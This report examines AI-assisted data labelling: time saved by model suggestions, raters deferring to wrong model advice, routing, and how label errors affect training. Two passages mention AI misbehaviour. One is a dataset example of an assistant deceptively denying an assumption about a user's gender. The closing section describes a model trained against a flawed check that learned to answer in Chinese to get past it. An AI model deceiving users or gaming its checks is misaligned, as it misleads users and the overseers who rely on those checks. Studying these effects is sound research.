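In the same year, Ringger, Carmen and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Machine-Assisted Corpus Annotation through a User Study*, timed people of varying skill as they corrected a program's suggestions. The task was to tag each word as a noun, a verb or another part of speech. Haertel, Ringger and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the Costs of Sampling Methods in Active Learning for Annotation*, give the resulting formula for the time per sentence:

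seconds = 3.795 × words + 5.387 × corrections + 12.57.

Suppose a developer could train an equally good model on either 1,000 random sentences or 600 that are difficult for the model. The sentence lengths and corrections are hypothetical.

| | Sentences | Words each | Corrections each | Seconds each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | 20 | 2 | 99 | 27.6 |
| Difficult sentences | 600 | 40 | 8 | 207 | 34.6 |

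The second method needs 40% fewer sentences but takes 25% more hours. The formula is only a rough guide, because it explains about 18% of the variation in the times Ringger and colleagues recorded.

Haertel and colleagues used the formula to compare several ways of choosing sentences from a collection of newspaper articles. Always choosing the longest sentence worked rather well if annotators earned a fixed amount per sentence, but it was worse than random choice if they earned a fixed amount per word. If they earned a fixed amount per correction, random choice was slightly better than every other method. Random choice also took the fewest hours to train a model of low accuracy, but the best method needed 77% fewer hours to reach 96.5% accuracy. Nobody timed the labelling in this comparison, so the 77% figure depends on the formula being accurate.

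### Savings that depended on the annotator

Baldridge and Palmer timed two linguists as they labelled texts in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The linguists gave a grammatical label to each morpheme, the smallest part of a word that has a meaning. One was an expert who had worked extensively on Uspanteko and spoke a closely related language, while the other had never worked on it and used a dictionary. Each labelled clauses both with and without suggested labels, taking the clauses in their original order, at random, or according to the model's uncertainty.

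When Baldridge and Palmer compared two linguists over equal amounts of time, the expert did better than the non-expert under every condition. The expert took 4.1 seconds per morpheme on average, and the non-expert took 8.0. If each morpheme counted as the same amount of work, the two seemed about equally effective when they worked through the texts in order without suggestions, and the non-expert's best method even seemed to beat the expert's best.

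The next table shows how much the suggestions reduced the errors of a model trained on the labels, averaged over the first three and a half hours of labelling.

| How the clauses were chosen | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|
| In their original order | 6.3% fewer errors | 10.2% fewer errors |
| At random | 1.8% fewer errors | 5.9% fewer errors |
| Model least certain | 0.4% fewer errors | 9.9% more errors |

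The model's suggestions helped the non-expert more than the expert, but they did harm on the clauses the model was least certain about. Baldridge and Palmer point out that such clauses take longer or are easier to get wrong, especially if the annotator trusts the model. The study had only two annotators, so the differences between them may reflect personal habits as much as expertise.

Suggestions probably save raters the most time on easy items, which a developer who routes well no longer pays people to label. A time saving measured on a random sample of items may therefore shrink or disappear once routing is in place.

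### How to time a rater

Elapsed time runs from when a rater opens an item to when they submit the label, so it includes breaks and interruptions. Active time leaves out the idle gaps. Developers can estimate it by ignoring any gap longer than a cut-off such as two minutes, which works well enough for tweets but badly for long documents, because an expert may read for ten minutes without touching the keyboard. A cut-off could also bias the comparison if the AI help gives raters more to click on, since their reading would then be less likely to be counted as idle time.

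Raters get faster with practice, and this can easily be mistaken for time saved by AI assistance. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three native speakers labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana without AI help. The median gap between one label and the next fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. If the raters had started using a useless AI assistant halfway through, it would have seemed to save them a lot of time.

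The usual remedy is to have each rater work both with and without help, with half of them starting with help. The developer should also swap the sets of items between conditions, so that the assisted set isn't easier. Baldridge and Palmer instead alternated between conditions in batches of ten clauses, so both linguists gained experience at about the same rate in both. These designs compare raters with themselves, which matters when one person is twice as fast as another. But raters may learn from the suggestions and then work faster without them, which would make the help look less useful than it is.

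Alternatively, a developer can randomly assign each rater to work only with AI assistance or only without it. This prevents raters from carrying over what they learn from one condition to the other, but it takes more raters to average out the differences in their speed.

Labelling times are also skewed, with many short times and a few very long ones. Researchers often analyse the logarithms of these times so that a few slow items don't dominate the result. A difference in average log time corresponds to a percentage change in the typical time (the geometric mean), but developers pay for the total time, so they should look at both. Suppose ten items take 60 seconds each without help. With help, nine take 40 seconds and one takes 400 because the rater has to work out what is wrong with a misleading suggestion. The typical time falls by 16%, from 60 seconds to about 50, while the total rises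 by 27%, from 600 seconds to 760.

Rater time should include the time spent waiting for the AI's help, reading it and correcting it. If assisted labels later need more checking or cause more disputes, that time should count too. How raters are paid could also affect the result, since a rater paid a fixed fee per item has a reason to accept suggestions quickly.

### Four recent comparisons

**Sentiment in restaurant reviews.** In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tested a labelling tool on eight computer science students who had experience of the task. For each opinion in a review, the students had to mark what it was about, choose a category, mark the words that expressed it, and say whether it was positive, negative or neutral. In "The pizza was delicious", the opinion is about "pizza", the category is food, and the word that expresses the opinion is "delicious". A sentence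 that praises both the pizza and the burger needs two entries.

Hellwig and colleagues had each student label 50 examples with a model's suggestions and 50 without, on separate days. They varied the order and swapped the sets of examples. With suggestions, the average time per example fell by 30%, from 34.8 seconds to 24.2. The reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 17 seconds for the saving, so the true effect could range from modest to very large. The study did not compare the quality of the labels, so some or all of the saving could have come from students accepting suggestions without checking them.

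In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 university volunteers marked when events in surveillance-style videos began and ended, identified the type of each event, and labelled it normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos with AI-suggested segments and five without, for a total of 180 sessions. The average session took 190 seconds without suggestions and 146 seconds with them.

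Gutiérrez and colleagues analysed the logarithms of the times and allowed for the order of the sessions, the length of the videos, and differences between volunteers and between videos. The suggestions changed the average log time by −0.263, which corresponds to a saving of

1 − e^(−0.263) = 23.1%,

with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 33%. The help didn't suit everyone, though, and more than a quarter of the volunteers were no faster with it.

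**Stories in Mandarin.** *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* tests AI assistance in labelling stories that people told from pictures. The labels record which of 17 elements, such as a character's goal or its outcome, each story contains. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 414 stories in about 3 hours, and people then checked its labels in about 3 minutes per story, or 21 hours in total. The paper compares these 24 hours with an estimated 69 hours of fully manual work, a saving of 65%. Counting only the 21 hours of checking, the saving in rater time is about 70%.

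But the 69 hours are an estimate, based on 10 minutes for each of the 414 stories. If practice had brought the manual time down to 5 minutes per story, the saving would have been about 40%. The researchers also had two people independently label 64 of the stories to test whether the models were good enough. At 10 minutes per story, that took another 21 hours, as long as all the later checking. In a project with thousands of stories, this test could add much less time per story.

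**Themes in conversations.** In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) preregistered the prediction that AI suggestions would make crowd workers faster. The 410 workers read excerpts averaging 592 characters from community discussions and selected the themes that applied. The main set came from New York conversations about COVID-19 and vaccination and had 20 possible themes. A second set, from Boston, had 41 themes about local problems such as housing and safety. Each worker took part in only one condition.

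Contrary to the prediction, workers with help took longer, at 66 to 91 seconds per New York excerpt compared with 54 seconds for those without. But they also had to rate the suggestions after each excerpt, which may explain some or all of the difference.

That extra question probably doesn't hide a large saving, though a small one is possible. If the pre-selected themes had saved 30%, as the suggestions did in the sentiment study, the labelling would have taken about 38 seconds and the extra question another 28, which is a long time to choose between three answers.

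| Study | Form of help | Time without help | Time with help | Change | Unassisted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellwig and colleagues | Suggested entries | 34.8 s | 24.2 s | −30% | Measured |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues | Suggested segments | 190 s | 146 s | −23% | Measured |
| Mandarin stories | Labels to check | 10 min | 3 min | −70% | Estimated |
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York | Themes already selected | 54.3 s | 66.2 s | +22% | Measured |
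| Schroeder and colleagues, New York | List from GPT-4 | 54.3 s | 78.0 s | +44% | Measured |
| Schroeder and colleagues, New York | List from Llama | 54.3 s | 91.1 s | +68% | Measured |
| Schroeder and colleagues, Boston | List from GPT-4 | 72.2 s | 84.4 s | +17% | Measured |

The largest time saving in the table is the only one without a measured baseline. The two studies that compared the same people with and without help found savings of 23% and 30%. Published results from outside these four studies vary as widely. Hellwig and colleagues cite savings of 73% for finding propaganda in tweets and 36% for marking up X-ray images. Schroeder and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people took longer to code text with AI suggestions.

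### When checking is faster than producing

Assistance saves time only if the work it removes takes longer than the checking it adds. The four studies broadly fit this rule, but they also show that recording the label can be a substantial part of the work.

Recording labels took a lot of effort in the sentiment study, where students had to mark phrases and fill in several fields for every opinion, and in the video study, where volunteers had to draw segments on a timeline. Suggestions did much of that work for them. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, workers only had to click on themes. At an ordinary speed of around 240 words a minute, an excerpt of about 100 words takes 25 seconds to read, nearly half of the 54 seconds that unassisted workers needed. The suggestions didn't shorten the reading, and they gave workers something else to consider.

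How the suggestions are displayed also affects rater time. When GPT-4's suggestions were listed below the excerpt, workers had to read them and then find the same themes in the form. Workers were 12 seconds faster when the form already had those themes selected, but still slower than workers without help.

Suggestions can save time even when they need correcting. The volunteers in the video study accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65%, relabelled 50%, and split or merged 57%, often making several changes to the same segment. They were still faster on average with suggestions, and their comments suggest that the main benefit was having an initial division of the video to work from. Moving a boundary is quick, so a rough suggestion can save a lot of mechanical work.

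Rough suggestions are probably less useful when the work is mostly judgement. *Is it worth the effort?* tested them in frame labelling, in which people decide what kind of situation a word describes. It found no conclusive evidence that annotators worked faster when they started from labels a program had assigned.

The saving on the Mandarin stories is harder to explain. Deciding which of 17 elements a story contains seems similar to deciding which of 20 themes an excerpt contains, yet the estimated saving was 70% for the stories and zero for the excerpts. The quality of the suggestions may be part of the reason. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with trained raters almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.87 on Cohen's kappa). GPT-4's themes often differed from the ones that unassisted crowd workers chose, so a careful worker had more to think about. The raters in the Mandarin study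 also had training and clear scoring rules, which should make a suggested label quicker to confirm. Alternatively, the true saving may have been smaller than 70%.

Better suggestions can save only a limited amount of time, because someone still has to check them. Under the formula from Ringger and colleagues, a 20-word sentence takes about 142 seconds to check and correct if the suggested tags contain ten mistakes, 99 seconds if they contain two, and 88 seconds if they contain none. Reading 20 words takes about 5 seconds, so the annotator spends most of those 88 seconds confirming tags that are already right.

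### Long expert reviews

None of these studies timed a task that took longer than about ten minutes, and good timing experiments on longer expert reviews are hard to find. Much of the spending on expert labels goes to these longer reviews, such as GDPval's, which took 109 minutes and cost $86.

The short studies support very different predictions for a review of that length. If assistance cuts review time by 23%, as it did with the videos, each review becomes 25 minutes shorter and $20 cheaper. But if assistance mainly saves the effort of recording an answer, the saving might stay close to the 44 seconds per video, worth only 58 cents.

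If the assistance is only a suggested verdict, the smaller figure is probably more accurate for most long reviews. An expert comparing two legal memos still has to read both, and recording which is better takes only a few seconds. Providing gathered evidence can even slow raters down. It seemed to in the fact-checking study, although the raters who saw the evidence worked on a different set of sentences.

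Assistance could save raters much more time if searching takes longer than reading. A reviewer might spend an hour tracing formulas in a spreadsheet, and a model that points to the broken cell could remove most of that hour. The Mandarin study may be a smaller example. If the raters read each story in full while checking, reading took at most 3 of the estimated 10 minutes, and finding and recording the 17 elements took most of the rest. If they only skimmed, part of the saving came from less careful work.

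A developer who buys many long reviews can run a timing experiment on its own items. Suppose each expert reviews one item with help and a similar one without, and the difference between the two log times has a standard deviation, s, of 0.5. An 80% chance of detecting a 20% saving then takes about

n = 7.85 × s²/(ln 0.8)² = 7.85 × 0.25/0.0498 = 39

experts, who do 78 reviews between them. At $86 each, those reviews cost about $6,700. Most of this isn't an extra expense, because the developer can use the unassisted labels right away, and the assisted ones too if they prove accurate enough.

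### From seconds to dollars

The saving per label is

k × (seconds saved/3,600) × w − i − S/N,

where k is the number of ratings per item, w is the loaded hourly cost, i is the cost of inference, and S is the cost of setting up the help, shared among N labels. This assumes that the developer pays by the hour. If raters earn a fixed price per item, they keep the benefit of working faster until the developer negotiates a lower price.

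The suggestions in the study by Hellwig and colleagues saved 10.6 seconds per example. For a single rater who costs $25 an hour, that is worth

10.6/3,600 × $25 = 7.4 cents.

Given the study's margin of error, the rater time saved could be worth anywhere from about 2.6 to 12 cents per label. If inference costs half a cent per label, the best estimate of the net saving is 6.9 cents per label, or $690 for 10,000 labels.

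Setting up the tool might take an expert four hours at $120 an hour, or $480. That leaves $210 of the savings, or about 2 cents per label. With fewer than about 7,000 labels, the developer would lose money. If the rater costs $120 an hour, the 10.6 seconds saved per label are worth 35 cents, and the developer would recover the set-up cost after about 1,400 labels.

All of this assumes that assisted labels are as accurate as unassisted ones. When labels are very cheap, even a small increase in errors can outweigh the savings. If a wrong label costs $10, a rise of 0.7 percentage points in the error rate cancels the 6.9 cents saved per label.

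## Do assisted raters still catch the model's mistakes?

Assisted labels can be as accurate on average as unassisted ones and still be worth less. A developer can already get the model's labels for a few cents, so a rater adds value only by correcting the model's mistakes. Raters who copy the model can become more accurate on average while correcting fewer of its mistakes, as in this invented example of 1,000 items.

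| Correct labels | Model right (800 items) | Model wrong (200 items) | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 800 | 0 | 80% |
| Rater alone | 600 | 120 | 72% |
| Rater with AI help | 720 | 60 | 78% |

AI assistance raises the rater's accuracy by six points but halves the number of model mistakes the rater corrects. The 120 labels it improves in the first column are ones the model had already got right. A router that always chose the correct answer when either the model or the rater had it would be 92% accurate with the unassisted rater and 86% accurate with the assisted one.

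Over-reliance means accepting AI advice when it is wrong and the rater alone would have done better. The opposite mistake, rejecting correct advice, is also common. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the correct advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have scored only 64%, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. More detailed interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but didn't help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

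### Eight safety-related datasets

The largest study of this problem in AI safety is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), for which Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 items. The eight datasets include questions about whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI assistant's message is deceptive, and which of two replies a user preferred. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, so that people would have mistakes to correct. Three people rated each item without help and three with each of two kinds of help, and their most common answer became the label.

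Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave raters up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in each, to discourage raters from simply choosing the one with the highest confidence.

With subtask assistance, Gemini 3 Flash split the item into smaller questions, answered the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. It then split the unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

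Unassisted people were right on 62.5% of items and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they often made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. The two models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's, so a second model would have been a poorer source of corrections than people.

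The next table compares each kind of help with the standalone answers of the model that provided it.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Where the model was wrong, without help | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Where the model was wrong, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change where the model was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

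With subtasks, average accuracy rose by two points, but people corrected only about 320 of Gemini's mistakes instead of about 520. Accuracy rose for safe plans but fell for detailed, dangerous plans that a robot should have refused, from 89.7% to 84.9% with subtasks and to 81.2% with candidate answers.

Listing alternatives rarely helped raters correct the model's mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset and 16% on the preference dataset. In one conversation, an AI assistant gave an answer that assumed the user was male, then said it had no information about the user's gender. All three unassisted raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's panel included a defense of the second statement as truthful, though it also listed the correct reading, and two of the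 three assisted raters judged the assistant honest.

Raters often had little to do in the subtasks. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of them, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

The study's appendix shows that raters sometimes took much longer with assistance, but their labels were not consistently more accurate. In an extreme case from the preference dataset, three unassisted raters took 27 to 80 seconds and all chose the reference answer, while three raters with subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds and all chose the other one.

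Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that assistance caused the changes. They recruited raters for each condition separately and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill. But less skilled raters would probably have done worse on every kind of item, and the assisted groups did better on items the model got right. The model's influence on the raters is a more likely explanation.

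The size of the effect is less certain. On two datasets the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not, so the advice raters saw sometimes differed from the answer used to sort the items. Each method also used a different model, so it is impossible to say which method is better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found a milder pattern on 122 items where the model had low confidence. Showing participants two candidate answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right and made no significant difference where it was wrong, even though participants adopted 61% of the wrong suggestions.

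### Why routing did not recover the corrections

Confidence-based routing worked in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, so Shi and colleagues tried it on their datasets. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a dataset, a confidence measure, a way of calibrating it, and a pairing of people with a model. For each configuration, they chose the routing rule that did best on the test items, which overstates how well routing works. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points worse than using either the people or the model, whichever was better, for every item.

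Some configurations did help. Over all 3,163 test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unassisted people reached 68.0%, one percentage point above Sonnet alone. A perfect router would have reached 79.1%.

The main difficulty was that confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement among the three human raters did worse, at 64%. On unsafe robot tasks, there were also 39 cases where people were right but Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times. A router based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

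Routing also removes most of the benefit of assistance but not all of the harm. The router keeps the model's answer on 60% to 70% of items, so raters who have learned to agree with the model add little. On items the model got wrong, the combined system was still 7.2 points less accurate when individual raters had candidate answers than when they had no assistance. With subtasks, the loss was 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

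### Checking an answer the model has already given

Raters might resist a wrong answer better if they had time to question the model or do their own research. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this against "open consultancy", in which a model argues for its own answer, a more realistic baseline than the consultancy in the debate experiments. The model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

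In the first study, 192 crowd workers answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They spent about seven minutes per question talking to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still significantly below the model's 75%. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, though in an unplanned analysis it helped on questions the model had got wrong.

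In the second study, 106 freelancers were given GPT-4's answer and argument, then asked to spend about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research useful, so a better list might have helped.

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people treated support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. A bonus of $15 per correct answer in the study's second round did not prevent this.

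Participants earned at least $17.50 per question but did no better than the model, whose answers cost almost nothing by comparison. Ten people who researched the questions without AI also scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, but the group was too small to show that working without AI caused this.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed exam results from Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had outscored the model alone. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But it may mean that some of the gain came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't. If so, the advantage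 will shrink as models learn more of what people know.

### Experts defer too

Expertise reduces over-reliance on AI but doesn't remove it, so qualifications alone are a weak safeguard. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Because the researchers deliberately built trust and then planted many errors, these figures do not predict how often a real screening programme would go wrong.

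Deferring can also make sense for the rater. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models the choice as a comparison between the expected reward for being right and the effort of solving the item. If a right answer is worth b to the rater and working it out costs effort worth u, the rater gains by doing the work only if

own accuracy − AI's accuracy > u/b.

If five minutes' work is worth $1.67 to a rater and a right answer earns a $2 bonus, the rater would have to be 83 percentage points more accurate than the AI for the work to be worthwhile. *When Thinking Pays Off* therefore proposes a bonus for deciding independently, which would reward the effort itself.

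Beck and colleagues' experiment on company emissions fits this account. Crowd workers who had to type in the correct number whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct suggestions.

### What reduces over-reliance

Jain and colleagues found that showing raters evidence without a verdict helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, though the benefit disappeared once raters had more practice. Adding evidence that raters can check quickly can also make a verdict safer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review debt-collection cases with or without an AI tool. The tool gave a recommendation on whether each case met each of seven legal requirements, and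 linked each recommendation to quotations or tables in the case files, which averaged 55 pages.

With the tool, students' average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, slightly above the tool's own 93%, and their time per requirement fell by 26%, from about 49 seconds to 37. They caught most of the tool's mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. They also rejected 94% of cases where the creditor's request did not match the original complaint, while students without the tool rejected 61%. This comparison covers only 18 faulty reviews.

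This is the strongest evidence that assisted raters can save time and still correct the model. It comes from a task where finding the right page takes much longer than checking a quotation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. Checking an account of the model's reasoning may take just as much effort. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who received misleading output often kept their original answers or made them worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help.

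Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice has mixed support. According to *AI Watchdog*, such methods reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but three versions failed in a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians diagnosed cases more accurately with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, and the two orders did not differ significantly. Recchia and colleagues collected a first guess in both of their studies, yet participants grew more confident in wrong answers. A quick guess may commit people less than a considered judgement does.

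Results from *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) are more encouraging. Wrong advice misled question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer, and the teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from good advice.

Having raters judge each item fully before they see the model's advice saves no time, because they do all the unassisted work and then read the advice as well. In the worked example, this would raise the cost of an expert label from $40 to $44.50 if the advice took two minutes to check and cost 50 cents to produce. The cost would be about $41 if the expert saw the advice only after disagreeing with the model, which would happen on 13.2% of items. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective methods frustrating.

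*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, shows annotators the model's output only after they have judged the text themselves. This order gives the developer an independent label for every item. The model sometimes found examples that the annotators had overlooked, so comparing its output with their labels can improve the labels without influencing the first judgement.

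There is less evidence that training helps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that physicians benefit more from AI when they also learn how to use it. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, students with and without the tool all had 80 minutes of training, so the experiment does not show how much the training contributed. For an expert at $120 an hour, 80 minutes costs $160, or 16 cents a label over 1,000 labels. That is cheap enough to try, but a developer should test whether trained raters catch more of the model's mistakes.

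### What shared mistakes cost

Suppose two protocols each leave 600 of 10,000 yes-or-no labels wrong. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has also labelled every item. Under the first protocol, the raters' mistakes are independent of the model's. Under the second, 540 of the 600 wrong labels repeat the model's mistakes. An independent expert, whom we assume is always right, can check any label for $40.

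| | Independent mistakes | Mostly the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Items where rater and model disagree | 1,480 | 520 |
| Wrong labels among them | 540 | 60 |
| Wrong labels where rater and model agree | 60 | 540 |
| Expert checks needed to find 540 wrong labels | 1,480 | about 8,950 |
| Cost of those checks | $59,200 | about $358,000 |

Checking every disagreement finds 540 wrong labels under the first protocol but only 60 under the second. The expert must then find another 480 among 9,480 items on which rater and model agree, which takes

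480/540 × 9,480 = 8,427

random checks on average. The second protocol therefore needs about 7,470 extra checks, at a cost of nearly $300,000, to reach the same result.

Few developers would pay that much. If a wrong label costs $200, checking the disagreements under the first protocol is worthwhile, because finding each mistake costs about $110. The checks and remaining errors then cost $7.12 per label. Under the second protocol, finding a mistake costs about $350 among the disagreements and $700 elsewhere, so the developer would leave all 600 mistakes in place, which costs $12 per label. The first protocol is therefore worth $4.88 more per label, even though both have the same average error.

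A developer can tell which kind of protocol it has by splitting the cases in an ordinary audit according to whether the model was right. The worked example's random sample of 384 expert labels would contain about 38 mistakes by the model. Raters would have corrected about 94% of them under the first protocol and 46% under the second, a difference large enough to detect with so few cases. The split adds no cost if the developer has kept the model's labels, but the experts must do the audit without seeing them. The test costs more when the model is more accurate. If the model were wrong only 2% of the time, finding 38 mistakes would take about 1,900 expert labels and cost roughly $77,000.

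## What does a wrong label cost?

At an error price of $200, the developer in the last example would pay to check some labels and leave others wrong. The choice between protocols also depends on the error price. The next table adds two options to the worked example: a model that costs $2 per label, including its audit, and is wrong on 15% of items, and a vote of three independent experts. Each figure is the cost of a label plus the expected cost of its errors, c + λe.

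| Error price | Model | Assisted non-expert | One expert | Three experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$3.50** | $9.29 | $40.40 | $120.05 |
| $300 | $47.00 | **$38.29** | $52.00 | $121.40 |
| $1,000 | $152.00 | $108.29 | **$80.00** | $124.67 |
| $10,000 | $1,502.00 | $1,008.29 | $440.00 | **$166.72** |

The model is cheapest when the error price λ is below about $126, the assisted non-expert when it is between about $126 and $530, and the single expert when it is between about $530 and $2,260. The value of λ depends on what the label is for.

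### Random errors in training

Suppose labels are yes or no, and each has the same chance, e, of being wrong, whatever the item. Count a yes as +1 and a no as −1. An item whose true label is yes gets +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its average label is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, the signal is multiplied by 1 − 2e, while the random variation stays about the same or grows. Averaging n labels divides random variation by √n, so learning equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors.

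| Error rate | Signal left | Labels needed to match 10,000 perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 12,346 |
| 10% | 80% | 15,625 |
| 20% | 60% | 27,778 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a similar result for a method that trains a language model directly on preference labels, without a reward model. Their upper bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one is proportional to 1/((1 − 2e)√n), so keeping the bound unchanged as e rises takes the same increase in n. The method requires the developer to know or estimate the error rate.

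The formula also gives the price of an error. At a 10% error rate, the developer buys 5,625 extra labels to make up for about 1,560 wrong ones, or 3.6 extra labels per error. If the error rate is e, a random error costs 4(1 − e) times the price of another label from the same source. An error therefore costs less than 4 cents for a 1-cent model label and about $30 for the assisted non-expert's label.

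Multiplying each label's cost by 1/(1 − 2e)² gives the cost of the same amount of information from each source. This is about $47 for the expert, $13 for the assisted non-expert and $4 for the model. Unlike the cost per correct label, this measure doesn't favour coin flips, because no number of them would provide that information. It assumes that the developer has plenty of other items to label.

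### Evidence that most wrong labels are cheap

Several recent experiments suggest that most wrong labels do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of a reward model's training labels with random ones. The model's score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 when a quarter of the labels were random and to 0.757 when half were. Some of the random labels were right by chance, so the actual error rates were lower than 25% and 50%.

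*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) tested how errors affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check, such as a set of software tests, determines which ones are rewarded. The researchers trained a small model to write short Python programs. Each time a problem came up, they reversed all its test results with a fixed probability.

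With up to 20% of results reversed, the model's score stayed within one point of its score with correct results, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true loss could be more than four points. The model lost about two points at 30% and did much worse at 40% and above.

Labels from a model can also be good enough to train on. In the hate-speech study by Hakimi and colleagues, the $28 set of GPT-5.2 labels produced better classifiers than the $316 set of human labels for three of the four base models tested. Macro F1 was 0.024 to 0.045 higher for those three and 0.022 lower for the fourth. Part of the advantage came from the GPT-5.2 set being larger. With 3,800 labels from each source, the GPT-5.2 labels cost about $4 and worked about as well as the human labels or slightly better.

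The classifiers differed more in the kinds of mistakes they made than in their overall scores. Those trained on human labels wrongly flagged an average of 2.1 harmless comments for every hostile one they missed. The figure was about the same with GPT-5.2's labels but 3.2 with labels from Qwen3.5, an open model. If wrongly removing a political comment does more harm than missing a hostile one, Qwen3.5's labels are worse value than their overall score suggests.

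Classifiers trained on either model's labels were also more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. They were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their mistakes when trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% when trained on Qwen3.5's, compared with 2% to 14% for human labels. A service that sends human moderators only the comments its classifier is uncertain about would therefore catch fewer of these mistakes.

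### Errors that a model learns

Random errors partly cancel out, but raters and models tend to get particular kinds of items wrong. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls an error systematic if it pushes labels in a consistent direction, for example when a model does worse on one group's way of writing. Buying more labels from the same source repeats these errors.

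Human preference labels probably contain both kinds of error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the 321,600 labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, are noisy. If these were all random flips, the dataset would contain about as much information as 16,000 perfect labels. But people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the loss is probably greater on those prompts than on easy ones.

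In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to do arithmetic and planted different errors in the automatic check of their answers. Random errors only slowed the training. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even when the check rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

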